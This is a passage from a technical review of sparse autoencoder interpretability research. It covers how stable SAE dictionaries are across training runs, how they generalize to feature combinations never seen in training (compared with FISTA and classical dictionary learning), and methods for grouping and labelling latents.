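They then tested several designs on layer 12 of Pythia-160M, with 4,096 latents and 40 active at a time. AbsTopK keeps the strengths furthest from zero, whether positive or negative. In the table, overlap is the number of latents active in both SAEs divided by the number active in at least one.

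| Design | Reconstruction error | Similarity of matched directions | Overlap of active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| AbsTopK with a penalty for non-orthogonal groups | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| The same penalty and a five-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

An overlap of 0.398 means that two TopK SAEs agreed on only about 23 of their 40 active latents. AbsTopK raised this to about 31. On one synthetic dataset, the five-step encoder had raised the overlap from 0.487 to 0.997. On real activations, it had the lowest reconstruction error but also the lowest overlap, so better reconstruction doesn't guarantee a more stable SAE there.

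Nelson and colleagues call stability a "bare minimum". A stable dictionary can still be wrong, as it was in the early toy model, where all five SAEs learned combinations. In late 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, still listed instability between training runs among the main problems with SAEs.

### Combinations that never appeared in training

A dictionary of features should be able to describe new combinations of those features. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues tested this on synthetic activations in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026). Their smallest example compresses three features into two dimensions. During training, feature 1 occurs with feature 2, and feature 2 occurs with feature 3. The test pairs feature 1 with feature 3 for the first time.

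An SAE can do well in training without separating the features. Since feature 1 always appears with feature 2 in the training data, the latent for feature 1 could include feature 2's direction and still reconstruct every training example. On the new pair, that latent would wrongly add feature 2 to the reconstruction.

The researchers scaled the design up to 10,000 features. They also tested FISTA, an older algorithm that finds each input's feature strengths through repeated small corrections, whereas an SAE's encoder computes them in one pass. When they gave FISTA the true directions, a classifier using the strengths it found was about 97% accurate on unseen combinations at every size, so the activations still contained the necessary information.

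To find out which part of the SAE was failing, they kept its learned dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA. This barely helped, because many of the learned directions were wrong. They concluded that the dictionary was the bottleneck, not the encoder.

A classical method that learns its own dictionary and uses FISTA to estimate feature strengths did better on small problems. With up to 500 features, it reached 92% accuracy on unseen combinations, compared with 83% for a linear probe on the activations. But it also failed to scale, and with 5,000 features the directions it learned had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.25 to the true ones. More data helped the classical method on smaller problems but did not close the gap for SAEs.

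This seems to conflict with the synthetic results of Nelson and colleagues, where a better encoder made SAEs almost perfectly stable. But Nelson and colleagues used the better encoder during training, while Barin-Pacela and colleagues replaced the encoder after training. A good encoder may help an SAE learn the right directions even if it can't make up for wrong ones once the SAE is trained.

The researchers also compared the methods on text classification with two language models:

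| Model | Classical dictionary with FISTA | SAE | Probe on the activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 92.38% | 92.21% | 92.21% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 95.79% | 94.63% | 95.62% |

On Gemma, the classical method beat the SAE on all eight datasets and beat the probe on six. The differences are small, and none of these tests held out known combinations of concepts. Barin-Pacela and colleagues note that no public benchmark does this for natural language. Their evidence that SAEs fail on unseen combinations therefore comes only from synthetic data.

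### Parts, combinations and groups

If objects have $m$ properties with $n$ possible values each, there are $mn$ parts but $n^m$ full combinations, so the gap grows quickly with more properties. With ten values per property, the numbers are:

| Properties | Parts | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 100 |
| 3 | 30 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 50 | 100,000 |
| 8 | 80 | 100,000,000 |

Suppose 1% of tokens describe such objects and all combinations are equally common. With five properties, each combination would occur once in 10 million tokens. By Templeton and colleagues' frequency rule, an SAE with 12 million working latents would have about an even chance of having a latent for each one. With six properties, each combination would be ten times rarer, so most would have no latent of their own. An SAE ten times as wide could cover only one more property with the same odds.

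A realistic dictionary therefore can't have a latent for every combination, but it can have latents for the common ones. This fits Clarke and colleagues' finding that clusters shrink as SAEs get wider. The dictionary has to represent rarer combinations using latents for their parts or for smaller combinations, so a very wide SAE could easily have latents for "red", "square" and "red square" at once.

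Some latents only make sense in a group, like the one that indicates a missing space before a weekday. Researchers therefore can't always label the 50 parts and work out the 100,000 combinations from them, as they could if each part always meant the same thing. The SAE with the weekday latent has 24,576 latents, which could form about $3\times10^{30}$ groups of eight. Checking them all is impossible, so automated methods use shortcuts.

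The co-activation methods take a shortcut by scoring only pairs of latents. A dictionary of 24,576 latents has about 302 million pairs. The largest Claude SAE would have about 560 trillion, but with 300 latents active on a token, a program has to count only about 45,000 pairs for that token. Rare latents need far more text. If two latents fire together once in 10 million tokens, seeing them do so 100 times takes about a billion tokens.

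Bhalla and colleagues chose the Ising model for this kind of grouping partly by comparing it with other measures on just nine latents. Repeating that comparison on many more groups would be useful, especially groups whose latents combine the way colour and shape do.

*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) groups latents by their directions instead of their activity. It sorts all the latents into 512 or 768 groups so that the directions in each group lie close to a low-dimensional space, then keeps the groups that span at least three dimensions. This step needs no text, and for a fixed number of groups, the computation required grows only in proportion to the number of latents.

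A search based on latents' directions could find a family of combined latents but miss the latents for the separate parts, which would be easier to find from how often they fire together. In the example with three colours and three shapes, the nine combined latents lie in a five-dimensional space, so we can tell from their directions that they are related. The six latents for individual colours and shapes are all at right angles and fill six dimensions, as six unrelated latents would.

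Labelling the groups automatically is harder. Most automated methods describe one latent at a time, often from its strongest activations, so they would probably mislabel the missing-space latent. A better method could show a language model examples from the whole group, including weaker activations, and ask it what changes when each latent is active.
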